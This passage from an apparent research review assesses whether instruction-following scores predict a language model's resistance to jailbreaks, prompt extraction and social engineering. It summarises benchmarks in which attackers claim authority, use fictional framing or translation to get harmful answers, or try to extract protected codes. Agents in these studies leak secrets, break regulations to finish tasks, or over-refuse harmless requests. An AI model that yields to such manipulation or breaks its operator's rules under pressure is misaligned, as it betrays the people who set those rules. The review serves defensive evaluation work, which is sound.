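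1 − C × k^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values the team used in a simulation, the average chance of success on one attempt is about 9%. If every request had that chance, nearly all of them would succeed within 100 attempts. Under the Beta distribution only about 74% do, because the requests that remain after the early successes are mostly hard ones.

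The mix of easy and hard requests can also reverse a ranking. In tests on GPT-4.1-mini, one jailbreak method did worse than another on a single attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of less than two percentage points. But researchers still disagree about how the success rate rises with more attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) assumes a different distribution and finds that success does not follow a clean power law, so predictions far beyond the tested number of attempts are less certain.

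Repeating an attempt adds no information if the model gives the same answer each time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes this problem in one of its own experiments, where all 100 attempts used the same prompt and the model ran with almost no randomness. It recommends checking how many of the responses were different.

A human attacker can do better than the formula predicts because he learns. If he finds that the assistant ignores claims of authority but becomes more lenient when a guest is in distress, p rises with each conversation. The hotel can reduce his chances by blocking him after three failed attempts. A useful test therefore has to state how many attempts the attacker gets and whether he can adapt.

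### Whether resistance is a stable trait

If a model's resistance changes with every new setting, no other test can predict it well. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed only the system prompt, keeping the harmful request and the jailbreak fixed. They compared the default setup with five prompts that gave the model a personality, such as conscientious or agreeable, without mentioning safety. They tested seven small open models against three jailbreak methods.

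In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and jailbreak method, at least one personality made the jailbreak more successful than in the default setup. The largest change was on Llama 2-7B, where one attack's success rate rose from 2% to 58% when the prompt described a conscientious personality. The same prompt raised the success rate of another attack on that model by only 4 points and had no effect on the third. Personalities also made some attacks less successful. One lowered an attack's success rate on Llama 3.1-8B from 54% in the default setup to 2%.

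Ordinary job descriptions had similar effects. In one test, the default success rate was 14%. Telling the model to act as a philosophy tutor raised the rate by 50 percentage points, and telling it to act as a performance engineer lowered the rate by 10. The hotel's system prompt also gives the model a job, so a success rate measured without that prompt may not apply to the hotel.

Park and colleagues summarise this variation in a stability score, which is 1 minus twice the standard deviation of the success rates. For Llama 2-7B under the attack just described, the six rates were 2, 14, 58, 16, 10 and 44%. Their standard deviation is 20 points, so the score is 1 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.60. An unsafe model can also score high. Vicuna-7B scored 0.977 because the attack worked at least 94% of the time under every prompt.

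Across ten rewordings of each personality prompt, tested on one model and one attack, the personality explained about 74% of the variation in success rates, so the changes were not just noise from the choice of words. A simple classifier could also predict whether the attack would succeed from the model's internal activations just before it answered. This correlation doesn't establish a cause, but it suggests that the system prompt changes the model's state before it produces a word.

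These are old, small models facing jailbreaks, so the result may not carry over to a leading model facing the hotel's caller. The tests by He and colleagues are closer to that case, and they suggest that resistance is partly stable. For the ten models tested in both Chinese and English, the rank correlation between the two languages is about 0.79. The same five models are weakest in both, but the order of the stronger five changes. GPT-5.4 had the lowest attack success rate in Chinese, and Gemini 3.1 had the lowest in English. The tasks in the two languages also differ in their stories and apps, so language may not be the only cause of the change.

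Within each language, attacks also succeeded much more often when the assistant could no longer reach anyone to check a story, although the attackers in those tasks also knew more about the owner. The evidence so far fits a general tendency to resist manipulation, which separates weak models from strong ones, plus large effects of the setting. A format score could at best predict the general tendency, so the hotel, choosing between two strong models, would still need to test them in its own setting.

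### Comparing success rates from different papers

Even if resistance were a stable trait, it would be hard to study using published success rates, because papers count success differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a paper in which a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method produced 392 responses to each request and needed only one selected response to succeed, while the older method was judged on a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses, so the comparison does not show which method is better.

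Nguyen and colleagues reversed a ranking by changing such conditions. Against Vicuna-7B, a method that rewrites the request beat one that wraps it in a fictional story, 64% to 32%. The rewriting method could use up to 25 responses and the story method only one. When each could use up to five, the story method won, 66% to 16%. The change also gave the rewriting method fewer starting points, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

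The grading method can matter even more. The same team translated harmful requests into less widely used languages, such as Zulu and Hmong, and graded the answers in several ways. A check for standard refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the attacks as successful, while a language model that judged whether the answer was useful counted 2.7%. In 31 of 50 selected answers from one of the models, the model had only translated the request back into English.

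A grader can also be unfair when it is equally accurate on every model. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time against both of two models, and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. Its errors differ, though. Their numbers imply that it catches 76% of the real breaches in model A and wrongly flags 16% of the safe answers, while for model B the figures are 90% and 30%. The measured success rates are:

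- model A: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%
- model B: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60%

Model B looks 14 points worse although the two models are equally resistant. A script that searches for an access code makes fewer such errors, which is one advantage of testing a specific rule like the hotel's.

Some tests also count answers to harmless requests as failures. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one set of supposedly harmful requests included a question about using adult dating apps. A model that answers this question scores as less safe than one that refuses, so the test rewards over-refusal.

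To compare a dozen models, the hotel would have to give each the same system prompt, attacker, number of attempts and grader, and include genuine guests alongside the callers. A public injection competition can expose many models to the same attackers, and a leaderboard can show how much effort it takes to break each model. The Resilience Gap, used by MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, compares each model's results with and without an attack.

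## The same rule with and without pressure

Nobody seems to have published a study that ranks models on both of the hotel's rules, the format rule with ordinary customers and the access-code rule with the caller. But several teams have tested the same models on similar rules with and without an attack, and their results are the most direct evidence on the question.

### RuLES: a secret in calm and under attack

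*Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (Mu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced RuLES, one of the first tests of this kind. It has 14 scenarios based on computer security and children's games, with 19 rules in total. In the simplest scenario, the model knows a secret key and must not repeat it. In another, several named people write to the model, and it must keep some of what it knows from some of them. Nine of the rules are prohibitions and ten are requirements, such as giving a fixed reply when the user sends a certain cue. A script of a few lines searches each reply for the forbidden or required words.

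The test cases come in three suites. In the Benign suite (475 cases), the conversation is unrelated to the rule, and if the rule is a requirement, the user then sends the cue. In the Basic suite (475 cases), the user asks the model outright to break the rule. In the Redteam suite (745 cases), the user mostly tries to trick the model, for example by disguising the request, twisting the meaning of the rule, announcing a new rule or presenting the request as part of a story. A model's score in each suite is its pass rate on a scale from 0 to 10, with separate scores for prohibitions and requirements.

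In some of the Redteam cases, the user resembles the hotel's caller, claiming an administrator's authority to change the rules. Most cases are closer to word games, and none has more than three user messages that count towards the result. RuLES is also old, and the best model in its published results is a version of GPT-4 from 2023.

The full results include 29 chat models that developers released themselves and that received the rules in the first user message. By this report's arithmetic, the rank correlation between their overall Benign and Redteam scores is 0.92. The ranking in calm conditions was therefore almost the same as the ranking under attack. The picture changes when the two kinds of rule are separated:

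| Score in calm conditions | Score under attack | Rank correlation (this report's arithmetic) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements | Requirements | 0.93 |
| Prohibitions | Prohibitions | about 0 |
| Requirements | Prohibitions | 0.77 |

Scores on prohibitions without pressure don't predict how well models resist social engineering, because they are nearly all the same. They range from 9.11 to 10.00 because a model rarely reveals a password when the conversation is about something else. The hotel would learn just as little by checking whether its assistant reveals the access code to a customer who asks about parking.

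The last row comes closest to the hotel's question. Giving a required reply on cue is like following a format constraint, and keeping a secret from someone who uses tricks is like protecting the access code. The overall correlation is 0.77, but it falls to 0.56 among the 12 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and to 0.27 among the 17 open models. Much of the overall correlation therefore comes from the commercial models being better at both tasks, which makes it less useful to the hotel if it is choosing within one of these groups.

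The scores diverged widely for two of the open models. Llama 2 70B Chat gave the required reply in 25% of the cases without pressure, compared with 60% for Qwen1.5-4B-Chat. Under attack, Llama obeyed 58% of the prohibitions and Qwen 39%. Six of the 29 models are versions of GPT and another six are sizes of Qwen1.5, so the models are not independent pieces of evidence.

RuLES gives little support to the idea that general ability explains good scores in both conditions. Mu and colleagues found that, among open models, scores on prohibitions had zero or negative correlation with standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Training is another possible common cause. The chat version of Llama 2 7B, which Meta had trained to avoid harmful output, did worse than the base model in both conditions. It scored 1.36 on requirements without pressure, compared with 4.84 for the base model, and 4.96 on prohibitions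 under attack, compared with 7.86.

The team also trained three small models on 475 examples similar to the Basic suite, in which a user asks the model to break a rule and it politely refuses. Scores on the Redteam suite rose sharply, which the researchers had not expected because the training examples contained no tricks. Llama 2 7B Chat went from 4.96 to 9.55 on prohibitions and from 1.31 to 7.41 on requirements. This is evidence that training on crude attempts helps models resist subtle ones, although the training and test scenarios were of the same kinds.

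For one of the three models, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, the calm score on requirements rose only from 1.92 to 2.04 after training, while the score on prohibitions under attack rose from 4.23 to 9.63. Anyone who compared only the calm scores would have concluded that the training had almost no effect.

### A format test beside an access-code test

Two of the same researchers later helped run a format test and an access-code test on the same models. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured how well models follow their system prompts, using several tests that differ in how hostile the user is.

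System IFEval puts the least pressure on the model. It takes IFEval's prompts and moves the format constraints into the system prompt, leaving the task in the user message. The instructions don't conflict, and a script grades the answer. This matches the hotel's format rule almost exactly. The team found that a model that follows constraints in the user message does not always follow them in the system prompt, so the test measures a slightly different skill from ordinary IFEval.

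RealGuardrails uses 14 system prompts based on real ones from OpenAI's GPT Store and HuggingChat, a public chat service. In 239 handwritten cases, the user makes a request that either fits the system prompt or plainly conflicts with it, without any special tricks. Another 504 cases include examples of unrelated tasks, such as translation, meant to distract the model. GPT-4o grades the answers, and its grades matched the researchers' on 94% of a sample of 134.

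TensorTrust comes from an online game in which players write instructions to protect an access code and other players try to get past those instructions. The test has three parts. In extraction, the attacker tries to get the code. In hijacking, the attacker tries to make the model grant access without the code. In the helpful part, the user gives the correct code and the model has to grant access. The overall score averages the three, so a model that refuses everyone cannot get a high score.

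These are the results for the seven commercial and large open models, in percent, with higher scores better throughout:

| Model | System IFEval | RealGuardrails, handwritten | RealGuardrails, distractors | TensorTrust, overall | TensorTrust, extraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 93.8 | 83.3 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.6 | 65.7 | 64.5 | 58.6 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 83.4 | 59.0 | 64.9 | 51.3 | 43.8 |
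| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 65.3 | 54.6 | 85.6 | 91.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.0 | 64.4 | 48.2 | 71.8 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.7 | 46.9 | 69.0 | 56.4 | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 73.8 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 49.3 | 31.4 |

To compare two columns, rank the models in each and let d be the difference between a model's two ranks. With n models and no ties, the rank correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

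For System IFEval and the overall TensorTrust score, the differences in rank from top to bottom are 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Their squares add up to 28, so ρ = 1 − 168/336 = 0.50. The same calculation, which is this report's and not the paper's, gives System IFEval a correlation of 0.86 with the handwritten cases, 0.61 with the distractors and 0.46 with extraction. The team also ran RuLES with its rules in the system prompt, and the correlation there is 0.71.

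The format score thus predicts best where the user is least hostile. The handwritten cases are also easier to predict from IFEval because about half of them add a list of banned words to the system prompt, and IFEval tests banned words too. With only seven models, though, chance alone could explain the difference between 0.86 and 0.46.

The hotel might choose the wrong model if it relies on format scores. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 8.5 points higher than GPT-4o on format, but it protected the access code in 51.4% of attempts, compared with 91.4% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained to follow its instruction hierarchy, also protected the access code much better than its format score would suggest. If that training is the reason, the format test did not detect its effect because none of the test cases contain conflicting instructions.

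The most informative results come from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model that the team trained further in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good responses, and direct preference optimisation trains it to favour the better response in a pair.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | System IFEval | TensorTrust, overall | Extraction | Hijacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
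| As released by Meta | 66.2 | 55.5 | 42.9 | 50.3 |
| After fine-tuning | 64.3 | 77.1 | 84.8 | 52.7 |
| After preference optimisation | 77.0 | 46.9 | 34.3 | 28.5 |
| After both | 83.8 | 78.5 | 74.3 | 76.4 |

Fine-tuning doubled the model's score for protecting the code and left its format score about the same. Preference optimisation raised the format score by 11 points but made the model easier to hijack. The model's extraction score also fell, though the drop is small enough to be due to chance.

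The training data may explain this, since the model apparently got better at whatever it practised. The fine-tuning examples included 12,541 conversations with attempted prompt injections. About a third of the preference pairs came from a dataset in which the worse response answers a version of the request with looser constraints. Combining both kinds of training gave high scores on both tests, so a model can have both skills. But improving one did not reliably improve the other, even within a single model.

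The attacks in TensorTrust still differ from the hotel caller's story, which would work on a person. TensorTrust's players were trying to beat a program, and many of their attacks use tricks that would never work on a person.

Mu, Lu and colleagues also showed that models break rules without any attack. They took the system prompt of a text adventure game and added between 1 and 20 simple rules of the form "if the player says this, reply with that". A model passed only if it followed every rule in the conversation. The pass rates of all five models they tested, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, fell toward zero as the number of rules grew. Real system prompts in the team's collection had about five such rules on average. So if the hotel's assistant leaks a code under pressure, the hotel needs to know how often the assistant would have broken the same rule without pressure.

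### When two format rules conflict

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem by testing each rule alone before putting it in conflict with another. They chose six pairs of IFEval-style constraints that no answer can satisfy together, such as "at least 300 words" and "less than 50 words", or English only and French only. They combined the pairs with 100 ordinary writing tasks and gave each rule in a pair priority in turn, which produced 1,200 prompts. They put one rule in the system prompt and the other in the user message, and a script checked which rule the model followed.

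The team also wrote longer versions of the prompts and tried three ways of separating the system's rule from the user's. The middle column below shows how often the model followed a rule in the simple prompts when no other rule conflicted with it. The right-hand column shows how often it followed the system prompt's rule when the user's rule conflicted with it, averaged over all versions.

| Model | Rule alone (%) | System rule followed in a conflict (%) |
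| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 40.8 |
| Llama 70B | 89.9 | 16.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 86.4 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 45.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 29.9 |
| Llama 8B | 80.3 | 10.1 |

Every model could follow the rules, but usually broke the system prompt's rule when the user wanted something else. The rank correlation between the two columns, calculated for this report, is 0.20. It rises to 0.49 if the baseline also includes the longer prompts, so a figure from six models is weak evidence. The individual cases are clearer. For example, Llama 70B was 4.5 points better than GPT-4o mini at following a rule alone, but it followed the system prompt over the user about a third as often.

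Emphasizing the system prompt's rule helped somewhat. When the prompt added that the model must always follow the rule, GPT-4o followed it in 63.8% of the conflicts on simple prompts, up from 47.0%. Models seldom mentioned the conflict, with rates between 0.1% and 20.3%. When the two GPT models did mention it, they almost never followed the user's rule, which Geng and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's training on the instruction hierarchy.

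The models' habits also interfered with rule-following. All six preferred lowercase to capitals, and longer texts to shorter ones when the length limit was set in sentences. A model may therefore follow a customer's wish over a hotel's rule more often when the rule asks for something unusual than when it asks for what the model would have done anyway.

This experiment isolates source discrimination well, because the same rule appears with and without a competing request and the model can follow it. But the user doesn't try to manipulate the model. They ask for a short text, as a customer might, and have no reason to think this is forbidden.

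In a second experiment, the team put both rules into one user message and attributed one to a chief executive and the other to an intern. Other versions contrasted an article in *Nature* with a personal blog, and a large majority of experts with a minority. For three models, the table gives the share of answers that followed the higher-status rule, counting only answers that followed exactly one of the two. The first column gives the same measure for the system prompt's rule against the user's.

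| Model | System over user | Executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 7B | 14.4 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 77.8 |

Geng and colleagues conclude that claims of authority, expertise and consensus influence models more than the system and user roles do. The figures support this for consensus, but for authority they are weaker than they look. Each rule in a pair came from the executive half the time, so a model that ignored status would score 50%. Qwen's 54.0% is barely above that, and Claude's 32.4% is below it. Qwen's large rise from 14.4% may come mainly from putting both rules in the same message, which removed the advantage that one rule had from being the user's.

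The team also did not test the claims of status against a system prompt. To find out what the hotel's caller could achieve, they would have had to leave the rule in the system prompt and have the user claim to be the executive.

### Pressure on workplace rules

Two studies from 2026 use rules with more at stake than a word limit. The first, *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues), uses a benchmark called MAC-Bench to test AI agents on 847 rules from laws and security standards, such as the EU's data protection regulation. One language model turns the legal texts into small rules that software can check. Another creates a work task, such as preparing a salary report, that is easier to complete by breaking a rule. A third builds simulated databases and file systems for the agent to use. A script or another language model then checks a log of the agent's actions for violations.

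The pressure comes from rewriting the request. A request at level 0 is neutral. At level 5, it runs to several paragraphs and combines an order from a superior with a deadline and a personal appeal. The main results compare the neutral version with four separate pressures (authority, urgency, empathy and deliberately vague wording) and with authority and urgency combined. These are the compliance rates, in percent:

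| Model | Neutral | Authority | Urgency | Empathy | Vague wording | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 | 99.2 | 78.5 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 84.3 | 45.6 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 40.2 | 62.5 | 71.4 | 48.3 | 35.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 62.1 | 75.4 | 81.2 | 86.5 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.0 | 42.8 | 59.3 | 61.5 | 52.4 | 25.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 95.3 | 30.1 | 45.8 | 52.1 | 38.9 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1 | 35.6 | 48.9 | 55.2 | 41.7 | 22.4 |

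Of the four pressures applied separately, authority lowered compliance the most, by 49 points on average. Under combined pressure, these six models still completed between 87% and 98% of their tasks, usually by breaking rules, instead of refusing to work.

The models keep roughly the same order across conditions. By this report's calculation, the rank correlation with the neutral condition is 0.77 for authority, 0.66 for vague wording and 0.89 for each of the other three columns. But the neutral scores all lie within about five points of each other, so small differences determine the neutral ranking. Claude 3.5 and GPT-5 are 0.1 points apart in the neutral condition and 38 points apart under authority, so their neutral scores would be of little use to a hotel choosing between them.

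The software around the model affected compliance about as much as the choice of model did. Under combined pressure, GPT-4o's compliance was 38.5% when a framework called AutoGen divided the work among several agents, and 72.1% when a single agent reasoned before each step. That 34-point difference is as large as the gap between the best and worst of the 12 models in the main comparison, which all ran in AutoGen.

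Of these studies, MAC-Bench comes closest to the caller's methods, because it uses pressures that people use on each other. However, its calm condition tests the same legal and security rules in a neutral tone, rather than format constraints. The requests also become longer and more complicated as the pressure rises, so some of the decline may come from the complexity. Zhao and colleagues identify some models only loosely, for example as "Claude-3", so the figures will be hard to check.

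The second study, *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), keeps one rule fixed and changes only a sentence or two around it. Twelve models acted as a purchasing assistant in a company's chat system and had to recommend a supplier for toner cartridges. A state regulation in the system prompt required suppliers to have an environmental certificate for purchases over $1,000. Certified suppliers charged $5,200 or more and delivered within about a week, while the others charged around $3,000 and delivered in two or three days. The company had told the assistant to keep costs down.

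In one version, the system prompt states the regulation as a command to use certified suppliers. In another it merely mentions that the state has enacted a regulation on such purchases. A third version keeps the command but adds that an audit is unlikely and that the fine is $2,400. The table gives the share of recommendations that complied, in percent:

| Model | Command | Neutral mention | Command and small fine |
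| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 93 | 93 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100 | 81 | 100 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 100 | 77 | 100 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96 | 72 | 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 71 | 88 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 40 | 34 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 32 | 48 |
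| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 19 | 62 |

A test using only the plain command would not distinguish ten of the twelve models, because all ten score 100%. With the small fine, the same ten score between 34% and 100%. Okamoto and colleagues attribute the drop to an effect known from studies of people, in which a fine makes a prohibited act seem like something one can pay to do. In one such study, parents picked up their children late from daycare more often after the daycare introduced a fine.

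Compliance with the plain command has a rank correlation of 0.41 with compliance when the prompt mentions the fine, and this comes entirely from the two models that scored below 100%. For the neutral mention, the correlation is higher, at 0.69. Both figures are this report's own calculations. A test without pressure can therefore partly predict behaviour under pressure if it is hard enough to separate the models, but it can still be wrong about individual models. Grok 4.1 Fast complied in only 60% of cases after the neutral mention, but in every case when the prompt mentioned the fine.

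A small fine is not social engineering, because nobody is deceiving the assistant. The study's other experiments, which are more like the hotel's case, include a manager who authorises an exception, an employee who claims authority or pleads a deadline, and reports that another company's assistant broke the rule and escaped an audit. Okamoto and colleagues report large failures under all these kinds of pressure. They also found that a model's results in the first experiments predict its behaviour in the later ones, which suggests a fairly stable disposition. Averaged over identical conditions, the models' compliance rates ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%.

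In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the assistant mentioned the regulation in its reasoning but still recommended an uncertified supplier, so forgetting the rule does not explain these violations.

The team reports that neither standard alignment benchmarks nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply. This doesn't directly show whether a format test would, because alignment benchmarks measure other things, such as truthfulness.

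### Reading the gap between two scores

When a model has a score with and without an attack, it is tempting to subtract one from the other and call the result its resistance. The Resilience Gap in the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark works this way. It takes the share of answers that do not violate a safety policy when the requests arrive in plain form, and subtracts the share when a jailbreak accompanies them:

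gap = calm rate − rate under attack

A small gap looks good, but a model can also have one because it was already failing in calm conditions. The RuLES scores for requirements include some extreme cases, on the scale from 0 to 10:

| Model | Calm | Under attack | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 10.00 | 8.64 | 1.36 |
| Gemma 7B, chat version | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 0.40 | 0.64 | −0.24 |

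GPT-4 followed the rules in 86% of the cases under attack and the other two models hardly ever did, yet GPT-4 ranks as the least resilient when resilience is measured by the gap between a model's scores with and without attacks. Yi's gap is negative, which would mean that attacks improved its rule-following. Dividing the two scores instead of subtracting them does not help, because Yi's score under attack is 160% of its score without attacks. The gap is only informative alongside the score without attacks.

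Over-refusal can also distort such a measure. Zhao and colleagues use the absolute difference between the drop in compliance and the drop in completed tasks, which they call the Machiavellian Gap. They intend it to expose agents that keep succeeding by breaking rules. GPT-5, with 98.2% of tasks completed and 35.2% compliance under pressure, has a gap of 63 points. But an agent that responded to pressure by refusing every task would lose no compliance and nearly all of its success, so its gap would be close to 100, a worse score than GPT-5's.

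A gap is also the wrong quantity to correlate with a calm score. Suppose that, across many models, the calm rate B and the rate under attack A have nothing to do with each other and vary equally, each with standard deviation σ. The gap B − A then has standard deviation √2 × σ, and its covariance with B is σ². The correlation between the calm rate and the gap is therefore:

σ² / (σ × √2 × σ) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

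If resilience is measured as the gap between the calm rate and the rate under attack, models that follow rules well in calm conditions would appear much less resilient, purely because the calm rate is used to calculate the gap. If all the calm rates are close to 100%, the gap gives almost no information beyond the rate under attack. Gemini 3 Flash complied with the purchasing rule 100% of the time without the fine and 34% with it, so its gap is 66 percentage points. To learn whether the calm rate predicts anything, the hotel has to compare it with the rate under attack.

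## The argument that the skill carries over

There is a plausible case that a model's format score should predict how it treats the hotel's caller. It has three steps:

1. To keep a rule under manipulation, a model has to hold the rule in view while it writes and check its answer against the rule.
2. Format tests measure how well a model does this.
3. Models differ in this ability by enough to matter under attack.

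If all three are true, models with higher format scores should be harder to manipulate. An assistant that stops following its word limit halfway through an answer seems likely to stop following the ban on access codes too, especially after four messages about other things.

### Holding a rule in view

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* examines how models break a system prompt's rule when a user's request conflicts with it. A model can miss the rule, notice it but give the user's request priority, or reason correctly but still write an answer that breaks it. The team had a language model read the written reasoning of three models and sort their failures into these groups. They also placed up to eight ordinary exchanges between the rule and the conflicting request.

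Models generally broke format rules more often when more chat came between the rule and the request. For Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, a growing share of these failures came from missing the rule. In a separate experiment, the system prompt told Gemma to answer only in English, and the user asked for the previous answer in French. Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time with one exchange in between, and never with eight. But when asked directly whether the request conflicted with a rule, or whether its answer had broken one, Gemma was almost always right, so it could check its answers but did not do so unprompted.

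Violations of format rules fell by 81% to 99% when models had to review and rewrite their drafts. This is good support for the first step of the argument, at least for format rules.

The failures were different when a user tried to get a secret, either a protected code or the system prompt. Qwen mostly failed because it gave the user's request priority. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed, it had usually reasoned correctly but leaked the secret anyway. In one case, a model wrote that it must not reveal a code, then summarised its instructions as pseudocode that included it.

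Checking also helped less against an automated attacker that revised its messages. Reviewing drafts cut successful attacks by 49% for Gemma and 30% for GPT-5.3, and many of the remaining attacks succeeded because the model approved a draft that broke the rule. The team also tried checking the user's message for conflicts before the model answered. This check flagged almost all of the attacks that still succeeded, so detecting the conflict was not enough to stop them.

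The first step therefore identifies abilities a model needs but leaves out source discrimination. The hotel's assistant could remember the ban, notice the code in its draft and still send the code, because it accepts that a duty manager can lift the ban.

### What a format score measures

A format test requires a model to keep following a rule while it works on something else. This ability seems fairly general. *VerIF* (2025) trained models with reinforcement learning on five kinds of constraint, such as length and keywords, and found improvements on most of IFEval's instruction types, including some not in the training data.

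But a model can also lose points on a format test through slips such as miscounting, and these can outnumber failures to choose the right instruction. In one of the paired text-processing tasks from *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, the system prompt tells the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, while the user asks for the system prompt with its capitals and lowercase letters swapped. The paper analyses answers from nine models where the answer matched neither instruction. For eight of the nine, the model had identified the right task but carried it out incorrectly in 69% to 98% of these answers.

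Training can also raise a format score while making the model worse at the task, as with the Tülu model that repeated keywords instead of solving a problem. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) report a similar case in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*. They trained Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small Microsoft model, to answer without reasoning first, and its IFBench score rose from 19% to 44%. When they asked it to shorten a book blurb and use at least five pronouns, it returned only five pronouns.

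### Whether models differ enough

Leading models differ by only a few points on IFEval, but weaker models are further apart. Zheng and colleagues ran five open models through IFEval and two tests of resistance. In the first, a set of jailbreaks tries to get harmful answers despite safety rules in the system prompt. The second is TensorTrust, the access-code test. These are the results before any extra training, in percent:

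| Model | IFEval | Jailbreaks that worked | TensorTrust attacks that worked | Legitimate TensorTrust requests handled correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 92.6 | 38.2 | 11.8 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.3 | 49.6 | 50.3 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.1 | 64.1 | 49.1 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.3 | 73.3 | 54.8 | 86.0 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 57.1 | 88.1 | 39.5 | 33.3 |

The models rank in the same order on IFEval as on resistance to jailbreaks, as expected if the skill carries over. The four Qwen models are within about 6 points of each other on IFEval but span 35 points on jailbreaks.

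However, the five models come in the same order on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so the format score adds nothing here to what a knowledge test would show. The rankings may match simply because some models are larger and newer than others. On TensorTrust, the order does not hold. Phi has by far the lowest format score but the second-lowest attack success rate. It also mishandles two-thirds of the legitimate requests, so its low attack success rate is probably weak evidence of resistance.

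### Training on simple rules under attack

Five models are too few to show whether the ability that format tests measure is what protects a model from manipulation. A more direct test is to train a model to follow simple rules and see whether it becomes harder to manipulate.

OpenAI first tried something similar in 2024, when Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the instruction hierarchy. They split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into compatible instructions and spread these over messages of different rank. The model learned to respond as if it had read the whole request at once. They also trained it on conflicting instructions, many of them written by an attacking language model. In these cases it learned to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction, or to refuse.

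Wallace and colleagues reported that the model's resistance to attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%. Its resistance to attacks they had deliberately left out of training, including jailbreaks and attempts to steal a password, improved by up to 34%. The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked like attacks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust*, the 2024 version had only three levels of authority and relied on language models as judges.

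IH-Challenge, which Guo and colleagues at OpenAI published in March 2026, has four levels and uses Python scripts as graders. Each task consists of a high-ranking message with one or more rules, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a script that checks the answer. The tasks come in four groups:

- Single rules resemble IFEval's. There are 19 types, including valid JSON, no emoji and a word that every answer must contain.
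- Combined tasks use two to six of these rules at once.
- Input-conditioned tasks ask the model to find something in a message, such as the latest city name, and report it in a fixed format.
- Anti-over-refusal tasks contain a harmless request reworded to look forbidden. For example, the model guards a secret PIN and the user wants a dummy PIN for testing. A refusal counts as a failure.

The team deliberately kept the rules easy. If a task involved counting, the attacker could win by making the model count thousands of words, which would not test whose instructions the model follows.

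#### One task step by step

One of the combined tasks has five rules in the system prompt. The model must use only ASCII characters (plain letters, digits and punctuation), avoid six listed words, never reveal a four-digit PIN, answer in valid JSON and include the word "translucent" in every response.

Suppose the user asks why frosted glass looks cloudy and wants the answer in plain text, not JSON. The feasible-set rule starts with all possible responses, B₀. The system prompt's five rules narrow this to B₁, the set of JSON objects that contain "translucent", use only ASCII and include neither the PIN nor a listed word. Many responses in B₁ explain frosted glass, so the model should answer the question, which narrows the set to B₂. No response in B₂ is plain text, so the set stays at B₂, and the right answer is a JSON object that explains why frosted glass looks cloudy.

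Here the rule has to apply to the user's instructions one at a time. If the whole message counted as a single constraint, the intersection with B₁ would be empty, and the model could ignore both the question and the demand for plain text.

The script then checks the answer against the five system rules and fails it if it breaks any of them. Because the script depends only on the system prompt, the grading stays valid whatever the attacker writes. But a JSON object containing only the word "translucent" would pass without answering the question. A model trained only on such tasks could learn to be unhelpful, which is why the anti-over-refusal tasks matter.

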